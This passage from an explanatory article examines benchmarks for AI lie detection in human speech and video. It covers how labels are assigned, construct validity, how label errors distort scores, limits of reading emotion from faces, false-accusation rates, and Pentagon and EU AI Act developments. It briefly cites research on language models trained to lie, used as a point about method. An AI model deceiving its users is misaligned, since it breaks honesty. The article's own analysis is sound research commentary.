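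| Diplomacy messages | Sender's mark | What the sender reported at the time | Wrong clicks, forgotten marks, mixed messages | About 95% | Roughly, but recipients were also players |
| MIDA | Cards and night actions | What the speaker had seen | Insincere opinions labelled neutral, mistakes in reconstructing the night | 84.5% (Ego4D), about 73% (YouTube) | No human score |
| MIntRec2.0 | Majority of three annotators | How viewers read a line | Shared misreadings, unclear categories | About 38% | Yes (72%), but ChatGPT got only the words |
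| MISID | Model drafts that four people checked | An interpretation the checkers accepted | Misread motives, mistakes carried over from the draft | 55% for lies | No human score |
| InfoCon | AI agents with the full story or the players' roles | What the wider evidence supports | Differences between film and book, clips that end too soon | 30% for six classes | No, students had the full evidence |

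Constant-answer accuracy ranges from 30% to 95%, so a score of 60% would be good on InfoCon's six classes and very poor on the Diplomacy messages. The last column also has gaps, and if nobody has judged the same material, a low score could mean that the model is poor or that the task is impossible.

The Diplomacy labels come closest to establishing both parts of a lie, that the speaker disbelieves her statement and that she wants it to be believed, because the player herself reports the lie while she still has a reason to deceive. Instructions to lie and Werewolf cards are mainly evidence of what a speaker believes or knows. A guilty verdict is less direct evidence of a speaker's state of mind because it concerns an event.

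### From a correct answer to a detected lie

A correct answer shows that a model detected a lie only if the label is true of the speaker, the recording contains enough evidence to recover the label, and the model used that evidence. Any of these conditions can fail on its own.

A label's accuracy depends only on how researchers assigned it, so a better model can't fix a bad label. The best check is evidence that researchers didn't use to assign the label, such as phone records that show where a defendant was. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that tests of lie detectors for language models need similar evidence, because models trained to lie often did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said.

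A correct label may still be impossible to infer from a short clip. Bian and colleagues name three pairs of InfoCon classes that could look alike without the wider story: full disclosure and leakage, withholding and evasion, and fabrication and counterclaim. They derived these pairs from the definitions and didn't measure how often people or models confuse them.

Human scores help show how much can be inferred about the labels, but they don't set an upper limit. philosophybear's classifier did much better with the MU3D transcripts than people did with the videos, so the words alone contained more information about the labels than the viewers used.

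That result doesn't settle what kind of information the classifier used, since it seems to have detected the speaker's feelings more than her dishonesty. Changing one part of the input at a time, such as by replacing the speaker's voice with a flat synthetic one, can help show what a model relies on. Separate InfoCon scores for films and games can also help.

### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is what a test is supposed to measure, and construct validity is how well the test measures it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain that researchers can't observe constructs such as teacher effectiveness directly and have to infer them from things they can observe. Each inference depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

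One of their examples closely resembles the courtroom clips. COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. But police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Convictions are imperfect evidence of crime for similar reasons, and using the courtroom labels also requires assuming that a guilty person is lying in the clip.

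Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. The table shows how each aspect applies to lie detection.

| Aspect | What it asks | Application to lie detection |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A test on which most honest people come out as liars needs explaining |
| Content validity | Does the test cover the construct, and only that? | MIDA's FALSE label leaves out insincere opinions |
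| Convergent validity | Do the results agree with other valid measures of the construct? | Models that do well on MU3D should also do well on other lies about feelings |
| Discriminant validity | Do the results follow some other construct too closely? | A lie score shouldn't mainly reflect how warm a speaker sounds |
| Predictive validity | Do the results predict related facts that the test didn't use? | Promises marked as lies in Diplomacy should be broken more often than others |
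| Hypothesis validity | Do the results support plausible theories about the construct? | Players should mark more lies when they have more to gain |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the results? | People who ask for a classifier's prediction may accuse others more readily |

Agreement between two tests is reassuring only if at least one is valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that use arrests, because they share a flaw. Labels based on viewers' votes could likewise agree with labels based on players' suspicions because both reflect whom people distrust.

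Consistent labelling doesn't guarantee validity either. Bian and colleagues ran their labelling system once with GPT and once with Claude, and the two versions assigned the same class to 89.4% of clips. But both models had the same evidence, definitions and instructions, so they could have made the same mistakes.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test convergent and discriminant validity. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, while benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability.

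They also checked whether some benchmarks fit a different concept better than their own. For this they calculated

R = average |ρ| with the other concept's benchmarks − average |ρ| with its own concept's benchmarks

where ρ is the correlation between two rankings of the models. A positive R means that the benchmark is closer to the other concept. One example is the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, which ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests. This matters because it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

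The same calculation could show whether a lie-detection benchmark behaves more like a test of emotion recognition. It would require running the same models on all the benchmarks, because the published lie-detection scores mostly come from different models and prompts.

A weak correlation would also be hard to interpret. Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks may disagree because one is invalid or because they define a concept differently. Detecting lies about feelings, for example, may well require different skills from detecting false alibis. A strong correlation could also mislead, since benchmarks in their study sometimes agreed more because of a shared format than a shared concept. Two true-or-lie tests might rank models similarly just because both penalise models that rarely answer "lie".

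Most developers of language-model benchmarks do not check validity this thoroughly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These figures are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

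The review left out benchmarks that need sound or video, so little of it applies directly to most lie-detection benchmarks. But its advice to first define what a benchmark is meant to measure would help here, because "deceptive" means different things in different benchmarks. It means a contradiction of known facts in MIDA, a broken commitment in some of the Diplomacy research, and almost anything a bluffing player says in Box of Lies. A model could get better at detecting one of these without getting better at detecting the others.

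### What wrong labels do to a score

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about language models as judges, associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity. This distinction matters for labels because random errors pull a score towards 50%, while systematic errors can raise it.

As with the laboratory clips, the score depends on the model's true accuracy, a, and the share of labels that are wrong at random, e:

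Measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a model's true accuracy is 80% and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 72% + 2%, or 74%. The distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so here it falls from 30 points to 24. A five-point difference between two models would shrink to four points, and researchers would need about 1.6 times as many items to detect it.

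If researchers know the error rate, they can reverse the calculation. With m as the measured accuracy,

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

This turns 74% back into 80%. It only works if the errors are independent, however, and label errors often follow a pattern that a model can learn. A more general formula uses s, the share of wrongly labelled items on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the label:

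Measured accuracy = a + e(2s − 1)

A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 70% if it never repeated the labels' errors and 90% if it repeated all of them. Its score exceeds its true accuracy if it repeats more than half of those errors.

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 courtroom clips, 500 of convicted defendants and 500 of honest witnesses. All the defendants' clips are labelled deceptive and all the witnesses' clips truthful, but the defendants tell the truth in 100 of theirs. A perfect lie detector would score 90% against these labels, while a model that only recognised defendants would score 100% despite wrongly classifying those 100 clips as lies.

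A model trained on a benchmark's own labels is more likely to repeat errors in those labels, because it learns the errors along with the correct answers. Researchers could measure this by checking a sample of labels against better evidence and counting how often the model repeats the errors they find.

### Inferring emotion from a face

Several of the systems described earlier infer a speaker's emotions from facial movements. Detecting a lie this way takes an extra step, because the system must also infer from the emotion whether the speaker is lying.

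*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the first step and criticises what it calls the common view, that each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. Someone could reliably infer anger from a scowl only if people reliably scowled when angry and rarely scowled otherwise.

The evidence for reliability is weak. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional events on average. The average correlation between the expression's strength and a measure of the emotion was 0.32. These results are still better than chance.

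Most studies don't report how often the expression appears without the emotion, although this can matter just as much. Suppose a man is angry 10% of the time and scowls during 20% of his angry moments. If he also scowls during 5% of his other moments, perhaps when concentrating, a scowl means a 31% chance that he is angry. If he scowls during only 1% of those other moments, the chance is 69%.

Smiles are also hard to interpret. In two studies, few judo fighters who had just won produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks, wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to show real happiness. The counts were 8 of 55 in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. All eight in the first study smiled this way while interacting with someone.

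Context can change what a face seems to show. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett describes a close-up of a woman's face whose meaning changes once viewers learn that she is Serena Williams, celebrating a win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A benchmark clip that leaves out the situation can lose the same kind of information.

Emotional cues also call for caution in benchmarks based on films and sitcoms, where the scenes are acted. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers' interpretations of the photographs also changed when they read the scenarios.

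*Mapping the Passions*, which refers to Barrett and colleagues' review, argues that tests of six basic emotions can't settle how much faces reveal. It cites evidence that people express dozens of emotions, including embarrassment and triumph, through combinations of face, body and voice. On this view, researchers have mostly tested a crude theory of expression and could learn much more from expressions by using richer statistical models.

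A later experiment supports part of this argument. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos and reported at least 21 kinds of emotional experience. The researchers could predict the average experience of each video very accurately from viewers' expressions, but expressions varied a lot from person to person.

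Both sets of findings can be true, because averaging removes much of the variation between people. Suppose each viewer's expression has a correlation r with the typical feeling that a video causes, and the rest is independent noise. The average expression of n viewers then has a correlation of

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

If r is 0.32 for one viewer, averaging over 50 viewers would raise the correlation to 0.92. Faces can therefore be an excellent guide to how a film affects an audience but a poor guide to what one viewer feels, and a lie detector usually has to judge one person.

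Knowing that person well might help. If someone always frowns when she concentrates, we could misread her by comparing her with other people instead of with her own past behaviour. Barrett and colleagues recommend studying individuals in many situations, recording posture, voice, physical responses and surroundings as well as the face. The two sides therefore agree more about future research than about how to read the existing evidence.

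For lies, the evidence is still limited: combining nonverbal cues helps somewhat, and comparing a speaker with herself may add only a little.

A perfect emotion detector couldn't establish whether someone is lying, because an honest suspect may also be afraid. Annotators' impressions don't establish what the suspect feels, either. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, distinguish how accurately people read someone's emotion from how they respond to that person's appearance. If a benchmark's only labels are what viewers thought someone felt, it can measure only the viewers' response.

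### Before anyone uses a score in an interview

A developer who wants to use a lie detector in real interviews should first say what decision it would inform. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends specifying how a score will be interpreted and used, for which people, and under what test conditions. More false alarms are acceptable in a tool that suggests which claims on a CV to check than in one that decides who loses a job.

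The test should then resemble that use, with new speakers in the same kind of interview and a decision threshold fixed in advance. The labels should come from evidence about what each person knew, and experienced interviewers should judge the same recordings. Researchers would also have to test whether applicants who know about the tool can fool it, and how interviewers behave with it, since some may trust it too much.

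Strong evidence about a tool's rate of false accusations is especially important when few people are lying. Suppose an agency interviews 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lying about something serious, and its tool catches 80% of the liars. Even if the tool wrongly flags only 0.8% of the honest people, about half of the people it flags will be honest.

Most of these benchmarks are too small to show that the rate is that low. If a tool makes no false accusations in n independent honest interviews, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. The agency would therefore need about 370 honest interviews with no false accusations to show that the rate is below 0.8%. A perfect record on MU3D's 160 true statements would only show that it is below about 1.9%, and a perfect record on the 60 truthful courtroom clips would only show that it is below about 5%. Both limits are too optimistic because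 some speakers appear more than once, so the statements are not all independent.

The agency would also need enough interviews to compare groups. In philosophybear's forced-choice test, the classifier judged 74 of 80 pairs from women correctly and 65 of 79 from men. It judged 73 of 79 pairs from White speakers correctly and 66 of 80 from Black speakers. Both gaps were about 10 percentage points and neither was statistically significant, but a real difference of that size would be serious in a security interview.

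Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, cites declassified slides and earlier statements to report that, as of July, the US Defense Department was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors criticised the idea.

The reply came on September 30, 2026, five days before the article appeared. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, said its current research on modernising the polygraph does not use generative AI, large language models, facial action coding, micro-expressions or voice analysis. It added that the department would continue to monitor new methods.

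The statement does not rule out other kinds of AI. The agency did not address models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language, and its list of exclusions did not include eye movements. In February 2026, Biometric Update reported that the agency's budget documents still described research on detecting deception from eye movements, including plans to collect data in the field, though without new funding.

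Field data would come from real interviews, but researchers would still need to find out who lied. If they used polygraph examiners' conclusions as labels, a model could score well by reproducing the examiners' mistakes.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer's lie detector that looks for fear or guilt in applicants' faces would probably fall under the ban, while one that analyses only their written answers might not.

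The Act classes AI "polygraphs or similar tools" used by police, migration, asylum and border authorities as high-risk rather than banning them, so developers must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. An amendment postponed these requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act will then require test data to be as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. A developer who relied on the courtroom clips would find that hard to demonstrate, because nobody knows how many of the clips' labels are wrong.
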